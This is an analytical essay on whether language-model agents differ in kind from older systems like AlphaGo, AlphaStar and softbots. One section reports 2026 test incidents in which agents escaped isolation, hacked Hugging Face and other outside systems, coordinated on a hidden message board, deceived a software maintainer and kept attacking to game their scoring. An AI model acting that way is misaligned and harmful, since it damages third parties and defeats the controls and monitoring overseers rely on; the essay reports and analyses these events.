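Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property". They build on a definition by Morris and colleagues, who measure it by the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance. If x_i is the system's score on task i, a simple version of the measure is

G(θ) = number of tasks i with x_i ≥ θ

The result depends heavily on the threshold θ. Of 45 simulated robot-arm tasks, Gato scored above 50 per cent of the specialist's level on 44, above 80 per cent on 35, and above 90 per cent on only 3. The list of tasks matters just as much. A list of Atari games would favour Gato over a language model that has never played them, while a list of office jobs would favour the language model.

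Generality comes in degrees, but there could still be a tipping point that marks a break. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scores suggest, though, that this break might not lie where the argument places it. They give ChatGPT-3.5 without tools and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools the same generality level, 3, so the generality was there before anyone added the agent loop. If generality alone made a system different in kind, the break would separate language models, including chatbots that take no actions, from other software. A supporter of the argument could reply that a system must have both generality and an agent loop to be new in kind. This would exclude chatbots for lacking the loop and AlphaGo for lacking the generality.

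### "Still intelligent agents"

Vicent Botti, a computer scientist who works on multi-agent systems, thinks much of the talk of novelty comes from forgetting earlier research. In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025), he goes through recent designs and finds problems that Wooldridge and others had already studied in the 1990s. An agent that decides whether to search the web or use a calculator is selecting an action, and a language model that divides a task among several others is doing hierarchical planning. He concludes that, at the level of concepts, agentic AI systems "are still intelligent agents".

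Botti nevertheless concedes that large language models brought a leap in capability, which has made much more general-purpose agents possible. He compares language-model agents with BDI agents, a design from the 1990s that stores beliefs, desires and intentions as explicit data. A hard-coded BDI agent has only a fixed library of plans, whereas a large language model can interpret an arbitrary instruction, break it into steps and write code to carry them out.

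With that concession, Botti and Su agree on most of the facts. Botti's argument works against the claim that agency began with language models, but it doesn't show that all agents are of one kind, because members of the same category can still differ in kind.

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) also shows similarities between old and new designs. It compares ten older architectures, many of them designed to model the human mind in software, with eight platforms for language-model agents and 42 more specialised systems. One of the older architectures, Soar, sets up a smaller problem whenever its rules do not settle what to do next. After solving it, Soar stores the solution as a new rule to avoid repeating the work.

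For each similarity, Fan and Lan recorded whether the modern designers had cited the older work and how fully they had implemented the mechanism. They scored implementation from 0, for a shared idea or label, to 4, for a control rule that changes with experience. They found that modern systems have substantial parts of the older mechanisms for memory, recovery from failure and choosing actions under uncertainty, but that the resemblance often came from independent invention rather than documented borrowing. PALADIN, for example, handles failures in a way comparable to Soar's but has a different internal organisation. No one had yet independently checked Fan and Lan's coding, so the individual scores are provisional.

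Their review mainly compares the control systems that surround a model. These look continuous with older work, and in some ways less complete, because no system they reviewed fully combined a lasting intention with rules for reconsidering it and the authority to change the method in use. However, Su and Arunkumar and colleagues place the novelty in the pretrained model, which the review says little about.

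### Games without instructions

It is hard to find a setting that a language model's training did not prepare it for. An agent that repairs software was trained on a huge amount of text about software, and probably also on programming tasks with automatic checks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, argues that current models can automate a domain if they have enough knowledge of it and the domain provides an exact way to check answers. On this view, developers still prepare the agent, but they do so during training and on a much larger scale.

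The paper gives an example from one of the Foundation's earlier benchmarks, which uses grids of coloured cells. The Foundation sent Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers without naming the benchmark or explaining which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning used the right colours anyway, which strongly suggests that its training data included such puzzles.

The Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to make this kind of preparation less useful. It consists of short turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. On each turn, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, which gives up to 4,102 possible actions. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things, and rely on basic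 ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and that some things pursue goals.

Each game has at least six levels, and an easy first level shows how it works. The designers checked that a million random steps would not beat any of the later levels. They also tested whether two games, A and B, were too alike. If L is the length of a program that solves a game, two games are probably too similar when

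L(A and B together) ≤ 0.5 · [L(A) + L(B)]

Suppose each of two games needs a 400-line program. If one 400-line program can solve both, the second game adds little.

Human testers solved every environment, though individual testers may not have solved them all. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with a human baseline, so a system that wins by trying everything gets less credit than one that works out the rules. Reasoning inside the model doesn't count as an action, so the score doesn't measure how much computation a system uses.

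Scores rose quickly during 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* reported scores below 1 per cent for the leading systems in March. In July, the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* reported 30.16 per cent for that model. In September, the Foundation published two results for Astra from the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9 per cent with a Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI-designed features for managing the model's record of the game.

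The Foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the figure to compare with other models. The surrounding software, not progress over time, added the other 37.2 points. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI (September 2026) claims that the model saturates the benchmark, but this is true only of the 99.9 per cent result obtained with that software. Abel and colleagues argued that a system's agency depends on where the observer draws its boundary, and the same is true of its general competence.

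These scores are good evidence that the best language-model agents can now learn unfamiliar games without instructions. They do not rule out preparation for this kind of game, because the format was already public when companies released these models. The Foundation believes that training on very large numbers of similar puzzles, whether intentional or not, affected its two earlier benchmarks. It keeps its official test games private, but companies can still generate similar ones for training. The games also share one simple interface, as AdA's tasks did.

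The rapid rise in scores is another problem for the argument, because it occurred among successive language models and so can't mark the boundary between language-model agents and older systems. If agents belong to a new kind because they are competent in unfamiliar settings, then by this test most language-model agents did not belong to it in early 2026. Reinforcement learners such as AdA might also have scored near zero, but that would not separate them from the language models of March.

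### Whether uneven competence matters

Language-model agents are also much better at some tasks than others. Reid and colleagues suggest that agents do comparatively well in software engineering because a computer can check the output and errors appear quickly. Agents struggle more in law, where a qualified person has to judge the work, and in long-term planning, where early mistakes compound and no one can look up the best plan. They also invent answers, lose track of long tasks and react to small changes in wording.

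Some researchers infer from such gaps that broad knowledge and the ability to reason about new problems are separate abilities. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) calls them "orthogonal" because language models scored above 90 per cent in many subjects of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but below 20 per cent on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The second figure was already out of date, since the winning team in the Foundation's 2025 competition had reached 24 per cent with a small model. The inference is also weak, because the puzzles may only be harder than the MMLU questions. To show that the two abilities are independent, researchers would have to find that models with more knowledge do no better on the puzzles.

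Uneven competence weakens the claim that agents perform well in settings nobody prepared them for, because they tend to be strongest where developers have prepared them most. It is less of a problem for the claim that they are general, because a system with passable skill in a hundred fields and excellent skill in five has a much wider range than one that only plays Go. People's abilities are uneven too, though *ARC-AGI-3* claims that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge of the domain.

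Unevenness may even support the premise about prediction. Tests on many Go positions are a good guide to how AlphaGo will perform in its next game, but seeing an agent repair a hundred programs is a much weaker guide to how it will handle a contract.

### Why a general agent needs a world model

If general competence required some internal feature that older systems lacked, the case for a break would be stronger. Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result of roughly this form. They consider an environment in which the agent sees the complete state, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The agent receives a goal g as input, and it has to do nearly as well as possible on a large and varied set of goals, many of which take several steps. One way to write this requirement is

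P(success | π, g) ≥ (1 − δ) · max_π′ P(success | π′, g)

where π is the agent's policy and δ is the largest shortfall allowed. If the best possible agent would reach a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must reach it at least 72 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that any agent that meets such a requirement must have learned an accurate model of what its actions do. They also give procedures for extracting the model from the agent's behaviour.

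A small example shows why this is possible. A button opens a door with probability 0.7, but an observer doesn't know this. The observer lets the agent choose between two goals for the next ten presses: at most six openings, or more than six. A capable agent chooses more than six, which has a probability of about 0.65. The observer then offers at most seven openings or more than seven. The agent chooses at most seven, which has a probability of about 0.62. From these two choices, the observer can tell that the button works between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time. If an agent made such choices well for every button and door, the observer could work out a model of the whole building from them.

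The theorem gives some support to the case for a break, because an agent cannot achieve many different multi-step goals through a few fixed habits. Broad competence of this sort is therefore evidence about what is inside the system. But the result applies to any agent that performs well enough, whether or not it uses a language model. A reinforcement learner could qualify in a small simulated world. AlphaZero also has a model of its game, since its search uses the rules, although its engineers supplied them.

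"General" also means something different in the theorem. Richens and colleagues mean that an agent can reach many goals in one environment, while Su means that it can work in many environments. Language-model agents usually see only part of the systems they work on, and nobody has shown that they perform close to optimally on a wide range of goals there. How accurate the theorem requires the model to be also depends on how well the agent performs, which fits the view that agency comes in degrees. Overall, the theorem favours neither side.

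### Prediction, government and the meanings of "in kind"

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain why generality matters to regulators. A specialised agent may cause serious problems in its own field, but they think it is unlikely to have systemic effects across many sectors. A general-purpose agent can carry risks from one sector to another, or behave unexpectedly when someone uses it in a context its developers did not foresee. This is a sound reason to treat general-purpose agents separately, though narrow systems can also have wide effects. A feed recommender, for example, can influence the political attitudes of a large population.

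So the argument can support drawing a line between general and narrow agents, even without a discovery about the nature of agency. A regulator, for example, could require broader tests for agents that accept tasks from many fields, because tests in one field show little about the others.

The argument does not identify a property that separates language-model agents from all other systems. Gato and AdA already had some generality, and Gato was trained partly on text. Pretrained world knowledge is a better candidate, since AlphaZero had none, but recommenders such as the one in *PLUM* now start from pretrained language models too. We also have too little evidence for a tipping point, because no one has measured the general competence of older and newer systems on a single scale.

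A property cluster fits the evidence best. Agents built on pretrained language models tend to accept new tasks in ordinary words, know something about many fields, attempt unfamiliar tasks without retraining, and make mistakes when their input contains misleading text. Pretraining on text helps explain why these features occur together, so it is the sort of mechanism Boyd's account requires. Knowing that an agent is built this way also supports some predictions that would fail for AlphaZero or AdA. The category has no sharp boundary, however, and Gato and the pretrained robot agents are borderline cases. Researchers have not yet scored a large sample of old and new systems to find out how many others fall in between.

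## Open action spaces as grounds for a break

AdA could not affect anything outside its simulated world. A language-model agent with a command line and an internet connection can change files, send messages and order goods, and its developers can't list in advance everything it might do. The break between older and newer systems might therefore lie in what an agent can do, regardless of what it knows.

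### Counting the actions

A system's action space is the set of actions open to it. In reinforcement learning, this is written A(s), the set from which the policy π(a | s) selects an action in state s. Leaving out resignation, a player facing an empty Go board has 362 possible actions: placing a stone on any of the 361 points, or passing. The set shrinks as stones fill the board. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives typical figures of about 250 valid moves in Go and 35 in chess.

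Berner and colleagues built OpenAI Five, which in April 2019 beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. At an average step, it chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on which character it was controlling. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, chose among about 10²⁶. According to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, each action combines one of several hundred types, such as moving or building, with a choice of units, a target and a time for the next action. A player with 50 units can choose which of them receive an order in 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, ways.

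The number of actions available to a recommender depends on the size of its catalogue and how many items it shows at once. If it picks one video from a million, it has a million possible actions. If it picks six different videos and puts them in order, it has about (10⁶)⁶ = 10³⁶.

A language model with a vocabulary of V tokens can write Vⁿ different strings of n tokens. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows (10⁵)¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens.

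| System | Possible actions at one step |
|---|---|
| Chess program | about 35 |
| Go program | about 250, and 362 on an empty board |
| OpenAI Five | 8,000 to 80,000 |
| AlphaStar | about 10²⁶ |
| Recommender ordering six videos from a million | about 10³⁶ |
| Language model writing ten tokens | 10⁵⁰ |

These numbers do not show a break. AlphaStar's action space was already far too large to list, and the imaginary recommender's is larger still. The figures also depend on how we count actions. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) cites an estimate of 10⁵⁰ actions per step for StarCraft, the same as the figure for ten tokens, while *AI and Wargaming* (2020) gives 10⁸ for StarCraft II under one of two ways of counting. If we count each token as a separate action, the language model chooses among 100,000, only slightly more than OpenAI Five did. AlphaStar's network also built each action part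 by part, with each part depending on the earlier ones, much as a language model writes a sentence.

The number of strings a language model can write also doesn't measure what those strings do. Suppose a model's output goes to software that treats the word "yes" as approval and anything else as refusal. The model can write 10⁵⁰ strings of ten tokens, but they have only two effects. Empowerment instead measures how much a system's actions can influence what it later observes. When each action always has the same outcome, one-step empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the system can tell apart. This model therefore has at most 1 bit of empowerment, compared with about 8.5 bits for a Go player facing an empty board. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest empowerment as one way to measure the causal side of efficacy.

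### Listing the actions and their effects

A better criterion asks whether the designers could have listed the system's actions and their effects, and which states of the world the system can reach by taking them. We can write the reachable states as

R(s₀) = { s : some sequence of actions leads from s₀ to s with probability above zero }

where s₀ is the state in which the system starts.

A set of rules can specify all 10²⁶ actions, which are too many to list one at a time. *StarCraft II* (2017), which describes the software that connects learning programs to the game, specifies about 300 functions and 13 types of argument. At each step, the software gives the program a list of the functions available, and using any other counts as an error. The game's code then determines the result. *Learning to Play* (2026) cites an estimate of 10¹⁶⁸⁵ possible states for StarCraft, so R(s₀) is enormous.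 But each of those states is a position in a match, so no sequence of orders to units can do anything outside the game, such as send an email.

An action in a closed action space can still be surprising, as AlphaGo's 37th move was, but the rules of Go had already fixed how a stone on that point would change the board.

Engineers have to do work to add actions to a closed action space. When Berner and colleagues built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, they supported only 17 of the game's 117 characters, removed items that let a player control several units, and wrote rules by hand for buying items. When the game's developer changed it, or when the researchers wanted OpenAI Five to use more of the game, they often had to alter the network and carry over what it had learned. They performed this "surgery" more than twenty times in ten months. A language-model agent that finds an unfamiliar program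 on a computer can read the manual and try the program without any change to the model.

At the lowest level, however, the language-model agent's actions are also easy to list. A keyboard has about a hundred keys, while AlphaStar had several hundred types of action. But the effect of pressing Enter depends on the program the agent is using, the other computers that program contacts, and the people who run them. The agent's designers wrote few of those programs and may not know that some of them exist, so they can't list the effects its actions could have.

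Recommenders are a difficult case for this criterion. Their engineers can list every item the software might show, but not every effect on the people who see those items, such as the shift in political attitudes that Gauthier and colleagues measured on X. So a recommender has a closed set of actions but a partly open set of effects. A defender of the criterion can reply that all of those effects pass through one channel, a person looking at a feed, and that the recommender can't add another. An agent that writes and runs programs can add channels. This is a real difference, but the partly open effects of recommenders show that older systems already had part of what the criterion describes.

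### What tools add and permissions remove

A language model without tools affects the world only through people or software that use its text. Su divides the tools that developers add into read-only ones, such as a calculator, and ones that change something, such as a program that sends email. A mistake with a read-only tool puts wrong information into the model's input, but a mistake with the other kind can do harm immediately, as when an agent mishears a colleague's name, "Sara", as "Satya" and invites the chief executive to a meeting.

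Letting an agent run code expands its options far more than giving it one more command. With ten commands, an agent can form 100,000 (10⁵) sequences of five. If it can also write programs, it can repeat commands, make one depend on the result of another, and run thousands of them in a single step. Web access adds every online service that accepts the agent's requests, including services launched after the developers finish testing.

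Su also mentions research in which language models make new tools. An agent can write a program, save it and call it later, so its set of convenient actions grows while it works. StarCraft players also gain new actions as they develop technologies, but the game's designers specified all the technologies in advance.

Permissions can also narrow what an agent can do. In *LLM-PySC2* (2024), a language model plays StarCraft II by writing the name of an action and its details, such as a unit or a place on the map. One of the game's three sides has more than 100 of these text actions, which the surrounding software translates into the game's own functions. The model could also write a command to delete files, but nothing on the computer would change, so its reach in this deployment is as narrow as AlphaStar's.

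Other restrictions are less complete. Su describes SayCan, a robot system that used a language model but needed a full list of admissible actions at every step. He also describes a Microsoft Outlook assistant that asked the user to confirm every action with side effects. Confirmation gives the user a chance to stop an action without removing it from the set. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars, and the same model could fill either role.

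*The AI Agent Index* surveyed systems available in 2024 and recorded the direct actions each could take. It left out systems that could not carry out a diverse range of tasks open-endedly, including some that only proposed fixes for code. Many of the excluded systems may have used the same sort of model as the included ones.

Whether a language model has an open action space therefore depends on the model itself, the scaffold it runs in and the permissions people have given it.

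### The softbots of 1994

In 1994, the computer scientists Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld described "softbots", programs that carried out a user's request by issuing operating-system commands and using internet services. The user stated what they wanted, and the softbot worked out how to get it. To send a memo to someone whose address it lacked, a softbot could plan to look up the address, find the file and send it. Softbots acted on real computers almost thirty years before language-model agents became common. If access to a command line and the internet were enough to make an agent new in kind, that kind would date from the early 1990s.

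Softbots were part of a wider enthusiasm for software agents. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, quote a 1996 survey whose author warned that companies that did not invest in agents might be "committing commercial hara-kiri". In 1999, the same author and a colleague wrote that expectations had been too high.

The softbots could use only the commands that programmers had described for them, although the operating system would have accepted any command. For each one, a programmer had to write down, in logic, what had to be true before the command and what would be true afterwards, so the designers could list a softbot's actions and their expected effects. The states it could reach were much less limited, since a message can go to anyone with an address and the recipient can do anything with it. Softbots therefore meet only the half of the criterion that concerns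 reachable states.

Older software agents also had trouble with information in ordinary language. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe the Semantic Web, a project that gathered momentum from 2001 and aimed to structure the web so that software agents could interpret it. Language-model agents can often use pages written for people, because they learned language and how such pages work during pretraining.

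Access to an open action space does not by itself make a program useful. Software that typed random tokens into a command line would have the same permitted actions as a language-model agent in the same place, and more than any softbot. But if it picked each token at random from 100,000, its chance of writing a particular ten-token command would be 10⁻⁵⁰.

So we should separate the actions a system is permitted to take from those it can select for a purpose. Softbots could select from a short list of actions people had prepared. The random typist can't select any action for a purpose, even though it is permitted almost all of them. Language-model agents are new in that they can use many actions nobody prepared for them, which depends on the general competence pretraining provides. The argument from open action spaces therefore depends partly on the argument from competence. Its additional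 point is that competence has wider consequences when developers connect the system to more of the world.

### Unauthorised actions during tests in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents had acted on outside systems without authorisation. All the cases they described happened during tests of how well models can attack computers. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

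The largest case occurred in July at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI found no effect on its products or its customers' data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents also gained access to the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and to a user's account at another service.

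An independent investigation by METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days.

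OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes unauthorised access to three organisations in six of those runs. Four runs affected the same organisation, and the agents reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another run, the agent published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, including one belonging to a security company.

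AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in July, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and to deceive the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

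These figures can't be used to compare the organisations, because AISI counted runs of a single exercise on two simulated networks, while Anthropic reviewed a very large number of runs from many tests. They are also weak evidence about ordinary use. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

### Whether a narrow optimiser could have produced these events

The goals behind these events were quite narrow. OpenAI attributes much of the July incident to reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. It gives the example of an older program that played a boat-racing game and kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. In July, many of the agents had already found the answer to their task by cheating, but they continued to attack Hugging Face for days because they believed the scoring software would also check how they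 had found it. OpenAI's version of the software did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

A narrow optimiser can therefore have the same sort of goal as a language-model agent and fail in the same sort of way, but it differs in what it can act on. The boat could only go round in circles. Even if a misconfigured network had given AlphaStar open internet access, it would have kept sending orders to its units.

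A reinforcement learner given a command line and no earlier training could in principle produce the same commands as the agents at OpenAI, but it would be very unlikely to find them. Vinyals and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem in StarCraft. A program that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it builds air units without knowing how to use them, and random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to build and use them well. They therefore trained AlphaStar on human games first. That training alone placed it above 84 per cent of ranked human players, and reinforcement learning later raised this to 99.8 per cent. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) notes that, with some 10²⁶ possible actions per step, even millions of recorded games leave most combinations of state and action unseen. Pretraining on human text gives an agent roughly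 the same kind of start at a command line as the human games gave AlphaStar, but over a much wider range of actions.

Narrow software has long damaged outside systems. Computer worms have spread without permission since the 1980s, and trading programs have disturbed whole markets. But a worm spreads by methods its author wrote into it, and a trading program acts through orders its designers intended it to place. Nobody at OpenAI had listed sending a message among the actions of agents that were supposed to work alone, but a service the company had provided for another purpose made it possible. Among the older systems compared here, it is hard to find one that discovered routes its designers had neither written nor noticed, as these agents did.

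### What the faulty tests explain

A sceptic could answer that people left these actions open to the models. This objection is most convincing for the incidents at Anthropic. The company told each model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, and reports no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

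The misleading prompt only partly explains the models' behaviour. In all four runs that affected the same organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real but continued the attack. Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded on poor evidence that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped on its own after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic acknowledges that three unplanned cases are too few to show that newer models behave better.

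AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible within the intended scope. But AISI found the same behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed.

At OpenAI, the connection was restricted and the agents had to defeat the controls, but the tests made this more likely. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests, and it estimates that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Axios reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but that the staff on call decided the test did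 not need to stop.

OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's scaffold and instructions. This is strong evidence that the deployment affects what an agent does, as well as what it can reach. These incidents are therefore a poor guide to how the same models behave in ChatGPT.

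Faulty tests explain why the agents could reach outside systems, or had reason to look for a way to, but not why they could use those systems once they found them. The faults also fit the criterion, because in each case experienced engineers were wrong about which actions or effects were available. Such mistakes are less of a worry with a Go program, since its only output is a move.

If the criterion marks a difference in kind, the difference is between deployments. An agent that can write programs, run them and contact outside services can create ways to produce new effects. Neither AlphaStar nor the language model that plays StarCraft through a fixed list of text actions can do this. Developers can also add permissions one at a time, which produces many intermediate cases. Code execution might be a tipping point because it lets an agent combine all its other permissions, but showing this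 would require testing the same model with and without it on a wide range of tasks.

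## Claims that language-model agents are less than agents

A language-model agent can take on almost any task partly because it receives its role, instructions and memories as text. Some researchers agree that it differs in kind from older software, but think that receiving these as text makes it less of an agent.

### Recognising the same agent twice

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that before we can say an agent plans or pursues a goal, we have to be able to pick it out and recognise it again later. They set four conditions:

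- *Identifiability*: an observer can tell the agent apart from its environment and from other agents.
- *Continuity*: it stays the same agent from one step to the next within a session.
- *Persistence*: it stays the same agent across separate sessions, and small disturbances don't radically change it.
- *Consistency*: its descriptions, aims and actions do not contradict one another.

They consider these conditions necessary for agency but not sufficient. Humans meet them through a body and a unified mind, corporations through stable legal practices, and older software agents through fixed code. Language-model agents have trouble meeting them because of four features of the underlying model. The model is *stateless*, so it keeps no record of one request when it processes the next. It is *stochastic*, so the same input can produce different outputs. It is *semantically sensitive*, so a small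 change in wording can greatly change the output. It is *linguistically intermediated*, because everything reaches it as tokens, including the description of the agent it is meant to be.

Suppose someone tells a model on Monday that it is a travel adviser called Ana, and on Tuesday gives it the same instruction, slightly reworded. Neither session has access to the other. If Ana recommends the train on Monday and a flight on Tuesday, we can't tell whether one agent changed its advice or there were two agents.

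Developers can give Ana a memory, but Perrier and Bennett argue that a stored memory is just more input text, which the model may contradict. Memory can also make an agent harder to identify, since two agents may run on the same model and share part of their memory.

One paper concludes that language-model agents "struggle to satisfy" whichever criterion of agency we choose. This is weaker than saying that the agents fail every criterion, but it is still too broad, because a coding agent easily meets Russell and Norvig's definition.

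Perrier and Bennett say that older software agents meet the identity conditions, but they don't examine AlphaGo or a feed recommender. Those two systems share some of the four features:

| Feature | AlphaGo | Feed recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless | Its networks are, but they receive the position at every move | Its ranking network usually is, but other software stores each user's history |
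| Stochastic | Only slightly, since it usually plays the move it has tried most often | Sometimes, if it tests posts at random |
| Sensitive to wording | It receives no wording | It takes no instructions, though the wording of a post may affect its score |
| Reached only through language | No | No |

Neither statelessness nor randomness is new with language-model agents. A ranking network may serve millions of people, with only their stored histories to distinguish one person's feed from another's, and it is no clearer than with a language model whether this is one recommender or millions. A reinforcement learner's policy can also choose randomly among several actions.

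The real difference is that the text in a language-model agent's input largely determines what agent it is. AlphaGo might evaluate a rotated board differently if its engineers did not correct for this, but nobody can turn it into another kind of player by describing one. Perrier and Bennett suspect that a system cannot become more stable in this respect without becoming less versatile. If they are right, they are objecting to the same flexibility that others count in favour of language-model agents.

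### Living things as the standard

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) start their account of agency with living things. Their simplest example of an agent is a bacterium that swims towards sugar. It meets the three conditions they consider jointly necessary and sufficient for agency.

The first is *individuality*. The bacterium uses its metabolism to continually produce its own parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. The second is *normativity*. Because the bacterium would break down without food, sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else wants. The third is *interactional asymmetry*, which means the system is the source of its interaction with the environment. The bacterium changes its own movement to reach more sugar. A hospital patient has a body and has needs, but is not acting when a nurse meets those needs.

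The first two conditions don't strictly require metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros think a person's habits can also sustain one another and form an identity, which gives the person goals beyond survival.

Barandiaran and Almendros say language models fail the first condition because people build and maintain them, and because running a model does not change it. They say models fail the second because developers choose the quantity that training minimises, and nothing is at stake for the model if it does badly. A model can often find its own mistake when someone asks, but Barandiaran and Almendros say it never notices the mistake without a prompt. Current coding agents react to failed tests and try again, but the user or developer chose those tests, so this would not give the agent norms of its own.

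Models partly meet the third condition. A bare model only responds to prompts, but in an agent loop its earlier output helps determine what it does next. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare model to the main character of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and guides himself with notes and photographs.

AlphaGo also fails the first two conditions. Its engineers built it and chose its reward, and its parameters stayed fixed while it played Lee Sedol. It partly meets the third, since it selects its own moves but waits for its opponent's. A feed recommender comes a little closer to individuality, because engineers retrain it on reactions to posts it chose, so its own activity shapes it. But people still keep it running and decide what it should maximise. These conditions separate organisms from software, so they group language-model agents with AlphaGo.

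Longin accepted goals that came from a designer and thought that every AI system meets the definition on which these conditions rest. Barandiaran and Almendros require a system to produce its own boundary and norms, so all the artificial systems compared here fail.

Agency probably does not require self-maintenance. A language-model agent could sell translations to pay for its computing time and stop running when the money ran out. Its existence would then depend on what it did, so it would come closer to having norms of its own. But it might plan and act exactly like another system whose owner pays for the computing time, and calling only one of them an agent would be odd. Barandiaran and Almendros can reply that their subject is *autonomous* agency. They accept that language models comfortably count as agents on the rival view that a mind is a system for drawing inferences from representations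 of the world.

### A history and goals of its own

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also defend a threshold, but theirs doesn't require life or consciousness. In their view, an agent is a system that things can be up to. It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. Three factors influence what an agent does: its *accessible history*, meaning what this individual has learned and achieved; its *adaptive repertoire*, meaning the ways it can act, which it can extend; and its environment. The agent's actions change these factors in turn.

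An agent may get its first goals from a designer, but it must be able to develop new ones. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil give the example of a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone and then tries to crack open other things it finds.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil apply the model to two systems from 2023. The characters in Smallville, the simulated town, have an accessible history in their stored memories and change their plans after meeting one another. The researchers think a case can be made that these characters are genuine agents within the simulation, but the simulation fixes the possible effects of every action in advance. The other system, Coscientist, used GPT-4 to plan chemical experiments and carry them out with real laboratory equipment. It had only four modules, such as web search and code execution, and it returned to its initial state after each experiment, so it had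 no accessible history. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil conclude that language-model systems are not agents yet, though a combination of the two designs might be.

AlphaGo is further from the threshold because the rules of Go fix its repertoire, its history does not grow during a match, and it never develops a goal beyond winning. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil similarly reject AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because people decide both what it predicts and how it learns. A recommender comes closer on history, because engineers retrain it on users' reactions, but they also set its objective. The threshold therefore places language-model agents closer to agency than AlphaGo, which supports the view that they have more of what agency requires, even if not yet enough.

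The verdict is also dated. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil themselves expected that systems meeting their conditions might exist by the time their paper appeared. Many scaffolds now keep memory between sessions, and agents can write and save new tools. Whether agents develop new goals is less clear. The OpenAI agents' continued attack on Hugging Face resembles a new goal, but they expected it to help their scores, so it may have been only a means to their original goal, just as the monkey's new goal may be only a means to food.

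### The "agentic facade"

In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) sort systems into three categories. *Agential* systems produce and maintain themselves, which only organisms currently do. *Agentic* systems give the impression of pursuing goals autonomously. *Non-agentic* systems are tools that don't give this impression.

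Gardner and Baulin put language-model agents in the middle category and call their apparent agency an "agentic facade". They argue that the model can produce behaviour that looks like an agent's because it has learned statistical patterns from an enormous amount of text. In their view, the model works by transforming large arrays of numbers, and words such as "belief" and "planning" add nothing to the mathematical description.

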